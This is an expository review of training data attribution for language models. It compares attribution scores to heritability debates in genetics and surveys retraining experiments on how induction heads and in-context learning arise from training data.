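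Each fact appeared in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that rank among the 50 highest-scoring documents. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods did poorly throughout. Recall stayed high for BM25, the lexical search formula, because each function had a unique name.

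Redundancy alone can't explain these failures. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one of them may well change nothing, but removing an unrelated document shouldn't have a larger effect. An accurate method should still rank the 50 above unrelated text or, at worst, give both similar scores.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the loss used to compute the gradients. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

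gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

The factor 1 − p shrinks a document's gradient as the model learns the document. For a token that states a well-learned fact, it might be 0.01, compared with 0.7 for an incidental word that the model doesn't expect. When the gradient is averaged over the whole document, the incidental words therefore outweigh the few tokens that state the fact. The gradient of the loss on the right-hand side, the negative log-odds, doesn't shrink in this way.

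Yu and colleagues made two changes. They computed gradients with the negative log-odds, and they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. They tested both on the simplest gradient method, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of misleading documents worded like the test questions:

| Loss | Recall, all tokens | Recall, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.30 |
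| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Together, the two changes raised average recall across all settings by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods where a comparison was possible.

Recall measures only corroborative attribution, so the researchers also ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, changing the loss increased the fall from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 percent. The groups of documents ranked highest by the new scores had a larger joint effect. Choosing the top tokens made little difference in this test.

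The new loss works even though the model was trained with the standard one. A plausible explanation is that removing the factor 1 − p restores some of the influence that a document had while the model was still learning the fact.

Some of the apparent dilution of credit among redundant documents is therefore an error that better scoring can correct. It is less clear how much better scoring would help with emergent abilities. CATT uses one-token answers and fine-tuning on a single task, and its facts depend on a few identifiable words. The evidence for a general ability may be spread over most of a document, as in a long list where every line repeats the same pattern, and keeping only ten tokens could discard much of that evidence.

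## Dividing credit among interacting causes and the comparison with heritability

Geneticists have long argued over a problem much like the one interactions cause for attribution scores. A plant's height depends on its genes and on soil, water and light, and none of these produces any height without the others. Geneticists nevertheless use a statistic, heritability, to assign the genes a share. Its critics and defenders have worked out what such a share can mean, and much of their argument applies to documents in a corpus.

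### Heritability as a share of variance

Heritability describes the differences within a population. Geneticists measure those differences by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest model, the variance of a trait, V_P, has a genetic part and an environmental part:

V_P = V_G + V_E

Broad-sense heritability is V_G/V_P, the share of the variance that goes with genetic differences of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* explains that V_G has parts of its own:

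V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I

V_A is the additive variance, the part one can predict by giving each gene variant a fixed value and adding up the values an individual carries. V_D comes from interactions between an individual's two copies of the same gene, and V_I from interactions between different genes. Narrow-sense heritability is V_A/V_P.

*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) discusses some imaginary plant populations. In two of them, equal numbers of plants of each genotype grow at each of three temperatures. The table gives their heights.

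| Population | Genotype | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Fall in variance if every plant had this genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | First | 5 | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| Additive | Second | 15 | 20 | 25 | 60% |
| Interacting | First | 5 | 10 | 15 | 66% |
| Interacting | Second | 27 | 20 | 13 | 34% |

In the additive population, the second genotype adds 10 units of height at every temperature. The total variance is 41.7 and V_G is 25, so the heritability is 0.6. Giving every plant the same genotype would remove 60 percent of the variance, whichever genotype it was.

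In the interacting population, the second genotype is 22 units taller at the first temperature and 2 units shorter at the third. The heritability is about 0.5, but giving every plant the same genotype would remove either 66 or 34 percent of the variance, depending on which genotype they share. Temperature changes the height of each genotype by 10 units or more, but it seems to account for only about 1 percent of the variance because the two genotypes respond in opposite directions and the changes nearly cancel in the averages.

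### Variance and causes

The best-known criticism of heritability is *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974. Lewontin wrote it during a dispute over the work of the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued from high heritability estimates that genes largely determine intelligence.

Lewontin argues that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He considers it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes. Northcott, in *Comparing Apples with Oranges*, suggests that such comparisons are trivial rather than meaningless. Genes and environment each make the difference between a full plant and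 no plant when the other is present, so neither could ever contribute more than the other.

The analysis of variance avoids this problem by explaining individuals' differences from the average. Lewontin objects that people then treat the result as an analysis of causes. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely when the environment does, which is why it is possible to treat inherited disorders of metabolism.

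The answer is also what Lewontin calls local, meaning that it holds only for the population's particular mix of genotypes and environments. If a grower moves all the interacting plants to the first temperature, every environmental difference is removed. But the variance more than doubles, from 49.7 to 121, because the genotypes differ most at that temperature, and this increase can't be predicted from a heritability estimate.

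Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction instead, which is the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. For the plants, this is the whole table of heights. He plotted older data on how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at all three, but many of the lines crossed, so which version did better depended on the temperature.

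Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects of genes and environment add up exactly, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so estimating it doesn't depend on the population's mix of genotypes and environments. Some geneticists defended additivity as a first approximation, like the first-order terms of a Taylor series. Lewontin replied that such an approximation describes only what happens near the point of expansion, and he ended by asking his colleagues to stop "the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Influence functions are also first-order approximations, so they have the same limitation.

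### Contribution and difference

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010; first published in 1988) distinguishes how much a cause contributed to a result from how much difference it made. Sober starts with physics, where it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. The two forces are in the same units, so they can be compared without reference to a population of other particles.

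Nothing like this is available for height. How much difference Jane's genes made to her height depends on whom we compare her with. The table below uses invented heights, in centimetres, to illustrate Sober's argument.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Genotype 2 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Genotype 3 | 170 | 180 | 190 (Jane) |

If all of Jane's neighbours had her genotype but grew up in the three environments in equal numbers, their average height would be 180 centimetres, and the 10 centimetres by which she exceeds it would be due entirely to her environment. If they instead all grew up in her environment but had the three genotypes in equal numbers, the average would again be 180, but the same 10 centimetres would be due entirely to her genes, even though Jane and her development would be the same in both cases.

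Sober then imagines a world in which the question about contribution would have an answer. In that world, unlike ours, genes and environments both supply "height particles", each of which makes a person slightly taller. One could count the particles Jane received from each source without comparing her to her neighbours.

Sober argues that additivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for dividing an effect among its causes. The table of heights is perfectly additive, since each step up in genotype or environment adds 10 centimetres, but this doesn't determine how much of Jane's height came from each. Her genes could supply 100 centimetres and her environment 90, or 20 and 170, because taking a constant from every genotype's contribution and adding it to every environment's leaves all nine heights the same.

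Conversely, we could count the particles from each source even if the effects of genes and environment were not additive. If one genotype released more particles in a warm climate than in a cold one, the table would show an interaction, but each of Jane's particles would still have come from one source or the other.

### Replies in defence of heritability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology think heritability is misleading about the causes of human traits. Neven Sesardic, the most forceful dissenter, accuses the critics of accepting weak arguments too quickly. He disagrees with Lewontin's followers partly over an empirical question, which is how large the interactions between genes and environment usually are. If they are usually small, crossing lines like those of the fruit flies are possible but rarely matter.

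Other defenders accept much of the criticism and narrow the claim. Lu and Bourrat point out that everyone agrees genes and environment are both necessary. Heritability is about a different matter, namely which of the differences that exist in a population explain its variation. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, interprets it as the amount by which the variance of an outcome O falls when one knows the value to which an intervention has set the cause C:

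V(O) − V(O | C set by intervention)

He agrees that the result may not hold in another population, but adds that many accepted causal claims in the special sciences have the same limitation. Anyone who rejects heritability on these grounds would have to reject those claims too.

Interactions among documents are more like interactions among genes than interactions between genes and the environment. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, argue that most genetic variance is additive. Part of their evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if gene effects add up, the correlation between identical twins should be twice as high. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared upbringing would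 lower that ratio and gene interactions would raise it, so the two could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues think this unlikely.

This result is surprising, because molecular biology is full of genes that depend on one another. Hill and colleagues explain it by how common the variants are. When a variant is rare, nearly everyone who has it carries a single copy, and a fixed value for that copy predicts its effect well. They calculated the additive share for a trait that appears if an individual has at least one active copy among several interchangeable genes:

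| Interchangeable genes | Both variants equally common | Most variants rare or nearly universal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 75% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

They also found that the frequencies which make the additive share small tend to make the total genetic variance small, so those cases contribute little to the overall figure. *Open problems in human trait genetics* similarly distinguishes biological epistasis, where variants interact at the molecular level, from statistical epistasis, where their joint effect on the population departs from a sum. Biological epistasis can be common even when there is little statistical epistasis. This supports additive prediction, but it also supports Lewontin's main point, because mostly additive variance is not evidence that the causes act independently.

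Experiments on yeast give a more mixed picture. Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, bred thousands of strains from eight founders and measured the growth of 9,344 of them in ten conditions. Broad-sense heritability was 95 to 99 percent, but narrow-sense heritability was only 38 to 76 percent, so a large part of the genetic variance was not additive. Yet allowing pairwise interactions among the genetic locations they had identified hardly improved predictions. Interactions between chromosomes were common but weak, and the significant ones typically explained about 1.5 percent of the variance. Evidently, a large share of the variance can be non-additive without a few strong pairs being responsible.

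### Documents in place of genes

For training data, the population is the set of corpora on which researchers retrain a model, usually random subsets of one large corpus. The rest of the comparison is as follows:

| Genetics | Training data |
|---|---|
| An individual | One training run |
| Its genotype | The documents in the subset |
| Chance events in development | The seed |
| The trait | The model's score on a behaviour |
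| Additive effect of a gene variant | A document's weight in a linear datamodel |
| Interactions between genes | Interactions between documents |
| Norm of reaction | The score for every possible subset |

The variance of the results then has three parts, which come from the additive effects of documents, the interactions between documents, and the seed. The share of the variance from the first two parts corresponds to broad-sense heritability, and the share from the first part alone corresponds to narrow-sense heritability.

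In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on hundreds of random halves of three data sets, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, to correct the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for seed noise. They report a noise-to-signal ratio λ, which is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The share of the variance that comes from the data can therefore be estimated as 1/(1 + λ).

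| Model and data | Training | Subsets × seeds | λ | Data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs | From scratch | 300 × 40 | 3.43 | 23% |
| BERT on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question | Fine-tuned | 400 × 20 | 0.19 | 84% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles | Fine-tuned | 400 × 20 | 0.39 | 72% |

The ratios are medians over test examples. For a typical photograph, the seed affected the variance more than three times as much as the choice of which half of the data to train on.

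These shares are local in Lewontin's sense, because they depend on how the experiment is designed. Averaging five image networks for each subset raises the data share from 23 to 59 percent without changing how the networks learn. The size of the subsets also matters. If documents' effects are additive and the seed noise stays the same, training on random 90 percent samples instead of halves would cut the share from 23 percent to just under 10 percent, because the samples would differ less.

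The three figures aren't strictly comparable either. The image networks started from different random parameters, while every GPT-2 run started from the same pretrained model. For GPT-2, the seed set only the data order and dropout, and Vary and colleagues also removed any effect a seed had on all subsets alike before estimating the noise. The 72 percent is therefore an upper limit on the data's share of all the variation between runs.

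The division of credit also depends on how we treat interactions between the data and the seed. Suppose half the runs include a certain document, half the seeds are favourable, and the model acquires an ability only if it has both. The document, the seed and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. The table averages over seeds, so it counts the interaction as noise and credits the document with one third.

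The statisticians Zijun Gao and Qingyuan Zhao have proposed a measure, counterfactual explainability, that would give the document two thirds. The measure is modelled on twin studies and compares pairs of outcomes that differ in one factor and share everything else, here two runs with the same seed and different data. The two ways of counting could give very different results near the threshold for an emergent ability, where a document may matter under some seeds and not others.

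### How much of the data's share is additive?

The LDS correlates sums of document scores with the true results, and the square of that correlation is the share of the variance that the sums explain. The best possible set of document weights explains, by definition, exactly the additive variance, and no other set of scores can explain more. So the squared correlation, once corrected for seed noise, is a lower bound on the additive share.

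For GPT-2, Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.464 for influence scores averaged over ten models, measured against results averaged over five seeds. The LDS is a rank correlation, and the bound needs an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Their conversion assumes that predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, which was roughly true in their tests:

2 sin(π × 0.464 / 6) = 0.48

Seed noise lowers the measured correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/5). Correcting for this gives a correlation of 0.48 × √1.078, or about 0.50, whose square is 0.25. At least about a quarter of the variance between subsets is therefore additive. Multiplying this by the data share of 72 percent gives a narrow-sense figure of at least 18 percent.

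The other three quarters could come from interactions, errors in the scores, or both. A better attribution method might raise the bound, so a low LDS can't show that documents interact. Showing that would require evidence that even the best additive weights fail.

Nor would a high additive share rule out interactions, as the corpus of two interchangeable documents showed. How high it is depends on the number of substitutes. Suppose any one of n documents is enough to teach a fact, and researchers train on random halves of the corpus. The additive share of the variance is then

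n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This is 67 percent for two documents, 27 percent for four and 1 percent for ten. The 27 percent matches the figure for two interchangeable genes, because an individual has two copies of each gene and any of the four copies is enough. With ten documents, though, only about one in a thousand half-corpora lacks all of them, so there is hardly any variance to explain.

In a test of four facts, stated in one, two, four and ten documents respectively, the additive share for the whole test is 79 percent, even though three of the facts have completely redundant sources. The facts with the fewest sources account for most of the variance, and the effects of those sources are closest to additive. A linear datamodel could therefore fit well on a broad benchmark and still fit poorly on the parts that many documents cover.

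### Many small effects

Genetics also offers a reason not to dismiss a document's score merely because it is tiny, since a sum of many effects can be informative even when no single effect is. Twin studies attribute roughly half the variance in cognitive ability to genetic differences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that single variants typically explain less than 0.04 percent. Geneticists add up the estimated effects of many variants to get a polygenic score, just as document scores are added up to predict the result for a subset of documents.

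This is harder with documents because every new observation of a document's effect takes another training run, whereas a common gene variant occurs in many people, each of whom provides separate evidence about it. Even with large data sets of people, heritability estimates based on measured variants fall short of those from twin studies for behavioural traits, a gap known as the missing heritability problem. A few hundred training runs are therefore unlikely to give reliable weights for billions of documents.

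Some traits depend much more on a single genetic location than others. In the yeast experiment, the strongest location explained 5.6 percent of the variance in growth on ordinary rich medium and 70 percent when cadmium was present. There is likewise no reason to expect all of a language model's abilities to depend equally on individual training documents.

### Do parameter updates count as height particles?

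The final parameters of a training run exactly equal the initial parameters plus the sum of all the updates, and under plain gradient descent each update is a sum over the documents in the batch. Human development has no equivalent sum. This looks a lot like Sober's height particles, because every document's contribution is in the same units and one can record it without comparing the run with any other.

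However, each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and two identical documents each move it 80 percent of the remaining distance to 1. The first document contributes 0.8 and the second contributes 0.16, so the parameter ends at 0.96. If either document is removed, the parameter ends at 0.8, so both have a leave-one-out effect of 0.16 despite their different contributions.

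By Sober's reasoning, the contributions are still meaningful despite this dependence, because one can still count what came from where. But the dependence limits their use. A scheme that paid authors by contribution would pay the first author five times as much as the second for the same text, only because of how the software shuffled the corpus. Averaging over both orders would credit each author with 0.48, but that figure would not describe the actual run.

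The larger problem is that how far a document moves the parameters doesn't measure how much ability it adds. A document can move them a long way in directions that don't affect the ability, and later updates can undo its effect. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* assigns each document a share of the change in test loss at each step. These shares are closer to amounts that add up to the outcome, as inches add up to a person's height. But with AdamW, each update also depends on earlier gradients, so even dividing the credit for a single step among its documents requires a convention.

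### Retraining at will

Heritability became important in human genetics because better experiments were impossible. As Lewontin notes, nobody can raise the same human genotype in a range of environments, so the norm of reaction for a complex human trait can't be measured. With small language models, researchers can put the same documents in as many different corpora as their compute budget allows. They can also vary the amounts of two kinds of text and train a model on each combination. Where they can do this, the results are much more informative than a share of variance.

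They can also avoid another difficulty, which arises when genes affect the environment. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, discuss an imaginary country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair are then correlated with low reading scores. Lynch and Bourrat argue that these differences in scores should count towards the heritability of reading, because the causal chain starts with the child's genotype. Others disagree, and Lynch (2017), in *Heritability and causal reasoning*, argues that ideas about agency and blame influence people's intuitions in such cases.

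Random subsets rule this out, because whether one document is included has almost no connection with whether another is. But a real corpus can have the problem. Suppose developers train a quality filter to prefer web pages that resemble Wikipedia. Removing Wikipedia before filtering would change which other pages the model trains on, while removing it afterwards would not. On Lynch and Bourrat's view, Wikipedia should get credit for the pages it helped to select. A developer deciding whether to license an encyclopaedia might want to include that credit, but someone studying what the model learned from the encyclopaedia's text would want to exclude it.

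### What every subset has in common

A cause that doesn't vary explains no variance, however important it is. Lewontin points out that the genetic variance of a trait may be small either because the genes involved have little effect or because everyone in the population has the same versions of them. Lu and Bourrat distinguish actual from potential difference makers. A gene that everyone shares makes no actual difference within the population, but it would make one if somebody changed it.

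In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, all 8,000 fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained model, so the pretraining corpus accounts for none of the variance between them. But without pretraining, each model would have had to learn English from half of a small set of Wikipedia articles, and would surely have predicted the test articles far worse.

Common kinds of text are in nearly the same position, even when researchers draw the subsets from the pretraining corpus itself. Suppose a million documents contain the kind of repetition that helps induction heads to form. A random half of the corpus contains about 500,000 of them, and the number typically varies by only about 500, or 0.1 percent. These documents would explain almost none of the differences between models, even if no model could form the heads without them. To find out whether the heads depend on these documents, researchers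 would have to train models on corpora in which the amount of repetition ranges from almost none to the usual level.

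## Retraining experiments on few-shot learning

Repetition is easier to control in a set of pictures than in a corpus of text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one, whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels, or it could find the same character among the eight examples and copy its label.

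Chan and colleagues called a training sequence bursty if its last character appeared three times among the examples. In the other sequences, all the characters were drawn at random. The researchers tested the models on characters absent from training, with randomly assigned labels, so memorised labels couldn't help. Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty. They also did better when training used 1,600 different characters instead of 100, which made each character rarer. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and a large number of rare characters.

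Natural text is also bursty and has many rare words. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of articles. A single document can be bursty, but a large number of rare words is a property of the whole corpus. Dropping one character out of 1,600 would hardly change that property, so little of it can be attributed to any single character.

Memorising and in-context learning competed in these experiments, and some models that first used the examples later relied on memory. One model kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance at in-context learning on the same kind of data, so the data alone didn't produce the ability. In a later theoretical analysis, Azizian and Hasan found that training on many rare and unusual tasks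 helps a model identify which task a prompt contains, but makes it generalise less well when training data is scarce.

Xiaochuang Han and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of few-shot learning in real text. They used gradients to find pretraining examples that move a model's parameters in much the same direction as few-shot prompts do, then trained a model further on those examples. According to Chen and colleagues, the selected examples contained more rare tokens than ordinary text, which fits the results on handwritten characters.

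### Corrupting parallel structures

Chen and colleagues tested a more specific source, parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that share a template. In their passage about infant mortality, one sentence contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and a later one contains "Infant mortality in 2013". A model that uses the first phrase can predict the second more easily.

To detect such pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one step on the last token of the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped with the last token of the later one:

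strength = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text just before it, and w and w′ are the parameters before and after the step. This resembles the tail-patch score that Chang and colleagues used for facts, but it measures how one part of a passage affects another.

Updating the model separately on each phrase would have taken too long, so they trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. On a sample of 10,000 passages, the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with scores from separate updates. The two phrases in a detected pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

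The researchers then took the highest-scoring pairs and replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token. The text came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's own corpus. They continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on this corrupted text, and trained other copies on clean text and on text with the same number of random tokens replaced. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew", with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives the average fall in above-chance accuracy, relative to training on clean text.

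| Corrupted tokens | Relative fall in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parallel structures | 51.1% |
| Parallel structures, except those that repeat the same two tokens | 37.9% |
| Other tokens that depend on distant text | 17.5% |
| Random tokens | 1.5% |

The damage was specific to learning from the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, the models trained on text with corrupted parallel structures did about as well as those trained on text with random corruption. The damage was smaller in larger models. Few-shot accuracy fell by 52 percent in the model with 345 million parameters and by 37 and 38 percent in the two largest.

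Exact repetition can't be the whole explanation, since corrupting only the other parallel structures still cut accuracy by more than a third. Accuracy fell by 82 percent even on a task that only required copying the input. Chen and colleagues infer that models generalise from one kind of pattern to another. But the corrupted text is full of patterns that break off in a random token, so it may instead have trained the models to rely less on patterns in general.

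That possibility is hard to exclude because every model could already learn from a prompt before the extra training began, and the researchers chose random tokens so that the noise would make the models unlearn the ability. The results are therefore strong evidence that predicting these phrases and learning from a prompt have something in common, but they don't establish that a model trained from scratch on text without parallel structures would fail to acquire the ability.

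### Influence on one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied the ability while it was forming. They traced an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Their method is an influence function with two changes:

influence of m = −∇f(w_h)ᵀ H_h⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(w_h)

The number f, previously the loss on a test answer, now measures how much the head itself raises the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. The vector w_h contains only the head's own parameters. The researchers used EK-FAC to approximate H_h, the curvature of the loss in those parameters.

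The scores therefore cover the attention parameters that Grosse and colleagues left out, and training texts can't score highly by matching topic or phrasing, because a random sequence has neither. Chen, Luo and Pan also computed the scores at checkpoints where the head was still forming, not in a finished model.

However, the method leaves out indirect effects, such as when text helps an induction head by strengthening the earlier head it relies on. The researchers traced these earlier heads, called previous-token heads, separately.

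They used the four smallest Pythia models and scored every training sequence in the chosen period. They then retrained the models over that period with Pythia's public data order and original settings. In one set of runs, they masked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, which has the same effect as deleting them. In another set, they inserted extra copies of the highest-scoring sequences shortly before the head formed.

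| Parameters | Training steps scored | Sequences scored | Sequences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 |

Deleting these sequences, just under 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the induction head in all four models. Duplicating high-scoring sequences made the head form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had a negligible effect. The same pattern held for previous-token heads.

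Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive. They included computer code, LaTeX, database entries, XML files with long strings of encoded data, and nonsense such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. A developer cleaning a corpus would probably throw some of this away.

To test whether a simple search for repetition would be enough to find such text, the researchers also inserted sequences with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the high-scoring ones, and with similar sources and predictability. These helped less than the sequences with high influence scores, so the scores must contain some information beyond a count of repeated phrases.

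Sequences chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the model's other induction heads, and had about a tenth as much influence on most other kinds of head. In the largest model, some heads weakened while others strengthened, as if one had taken over another's function. A change in a single head therefore doesn't reliably show how the model's few-shot learning ability has changed.

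The patterns could be transferred to new text. The researchers gave 2,000 top sequences from the 14-million-parameter model to another language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction-head score by 10 to 16 percent in all four models, measured at the end of retraining. The synthetic text worked better than the original sequences in small amounts but worse at 100,000 sequences, probably because the synthetic sequences were too similar to one another.

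### Concentrated influence and a shared end point

These experiments support both rival views about where abilities come from. The highest-scoring 10 percent of sequences accounted for up to half of the positive influence on the head, which is a high concentration. The retraining runs confirmed that the choice of sequences mattered.

But the altered models eventually reached induction-head scores similar to those of the unaltered models. Chen, Luo and Pan concluded that the head's formation is "a collective property" of the training data, and that the influential sequences mainly change how fast the head forms.

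They also found no single batch that set off the change. Influential sequences were spread evenly over the period, although the head formed abruptly. To check whether timing mattered, the researchers replaced the influential sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked whichever stage they came from, and clearly better than random ones. The head continued to develop even when the researchers masked a random 95 percent of the sequences in the period.

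A rough calculation shows how all these results can be true together. Suppose that every sequence pushes the head towards its final form, that the top tenth supplies half of the total push, and that the head forms once enough push has built up. AdamW largely corrects for the overall size of the gradient, so the average push per sequence matters more than the total. If the head normally takes 1,000 steps to form, the times would be:

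| Change to the data | Average push per sequence | Steps until the head forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Delete a random tenth | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Delete the top tenth | 0.56 | 1,800 |
| Duplicate the top tenth | 1.36 | 730 |
| Keep only a random 5 percent | 1.00, with more noise | About 1,000 |
| Delete every sequence that pushes at all | 0 | Never |

The calculation leaves out sequences with negative influence, and real training is much less orderly. But it separates how fast a model acquires an ability (the first five rows) from whether it acquires the ability at all (the last row). The two are easy to confuse when interpreting an attribution score.

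None of the deletions tested the last row. Deleting the top tenth leaves at least half of the positive influence in place. Masking a random 95 percent removes far more text, but the remaining 5 percent has the same mix of XML, code and prose as the full set. That result is good evidence that the head doesn't need many sequences, but it doesn't show that the head could form without any repetitive text.

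A delay matters less the longer training continues afterward. All four heads formed within the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, so a model that acquires one several hundred steps late still has nearly all of its training left. If an ability normally appears just before training stops, the same delay would leave the finished model without it, so a document that affects only how quickly the ability forms can determine whether the released model has it.

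The retraining experiments also used models with at most 160 million parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan scored training text for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 80 and 384 hours of processor time respectively, but they didn't retrain either model. The highest-scoring sequences for these models had looser repetition, such as alphabetical word lists and tables of monthly figures. No one has yet tested whether removing them would delay the formation of an induction head in models of this size.

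### Removing repetition from the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came much closer to testing whether the ability would arise without a particular kind of training signal. They trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. For one model, they excluded a token from the loss whenever that token and the one before it had already appeared together in the passage. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" would not count, because "The cat" appears earlier.

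This rule excluded 31.7 percent of all tokens, though they still served as context for later text. As a control, the researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens excluded at random.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that strongly attend to the token to copy | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
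| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Copying depended heavily on which tokens the researchers excluded. The control model also lost a third of the training signal but still scored 93.5 percent on the copying test, so the amount removed didn't cause the decline in copying.

The few-shot tasks in the table required answers that the model couldn't simply copy. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the right answer is "Cairo". Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, which can help a model that copies. When the researchers prevented this, the model trained without repeated pairs did better. Both models also acquired the ability to do these tasks at about the same time. For these tasks, the signal that produces strong induction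 heads didn't affect whether the ability arose or, apparently, when.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Accuracy was low on many tasks. On word translation, it was only 4 percent for the ordinary model and 6 percent for the one trained with exact repetitions excluded. Exact and near-repetitions together made up more than half of all tokens, and a model trained with both excluded did worse than the ordinary one on most of the standard tasks where the two differed significantly.

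The results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that parallel structures mattered even without exact repetition. Many of those structures would still have counted toward the loss here. If text with parallel phrases teaches a model to use examples, the model could learn this from "rates again in 2015" and "mortality in 2013" without being rewarded for copying a phrase word for word.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* offers limited evidence about in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan found that deleting influential sequences worsened the in-context learning score and duplicating them improved it. The score compares the loss late in a text with the loss near its start. They present this result as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but acknowledge that some other factor could affect both.

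Şahin and colleagues found that this score mostly measures copying. In their model without repeated pairs, the score got worse during training even as the model learned to do few-shot tasks. When they calculated the score only from tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The influential sequences therefore affect how soon a model learns to copy from earlier text. The deletions didn't test whether those sequences also affect performance on a prompt like "bread → pain", where the answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

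A strong enough change to the data may prevent even stable induction heads from forming, rather than just delay them. In the reweighting experiment by Lee and colleagues, some runs never formed stable heads, and Şahin and colleagues cite a similar result by Wang and Murfet.

### In-context learning without natural text

Documents are easiest to replace if a model can acquire few-shot learning from a corpus that contains none of them. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra et al., 2025) tested Evo2, a family of models with 1 billion to 40 billion parameters, trained only on DNA sequences to predict which of four DNA letters comes next.

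The researchers wrote 100 rules for changing one string of eight binary digits into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every digit. They represented the digits as DNA letters for Evo2 and as ordinary numerals for Qwen3, a family of language models. They gave each model up to 128 examples of a rule, then tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples in both families. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40 percent of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model got about 35 percent. Always giving the most common answer among the examples did much worse and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have been using the input as well.

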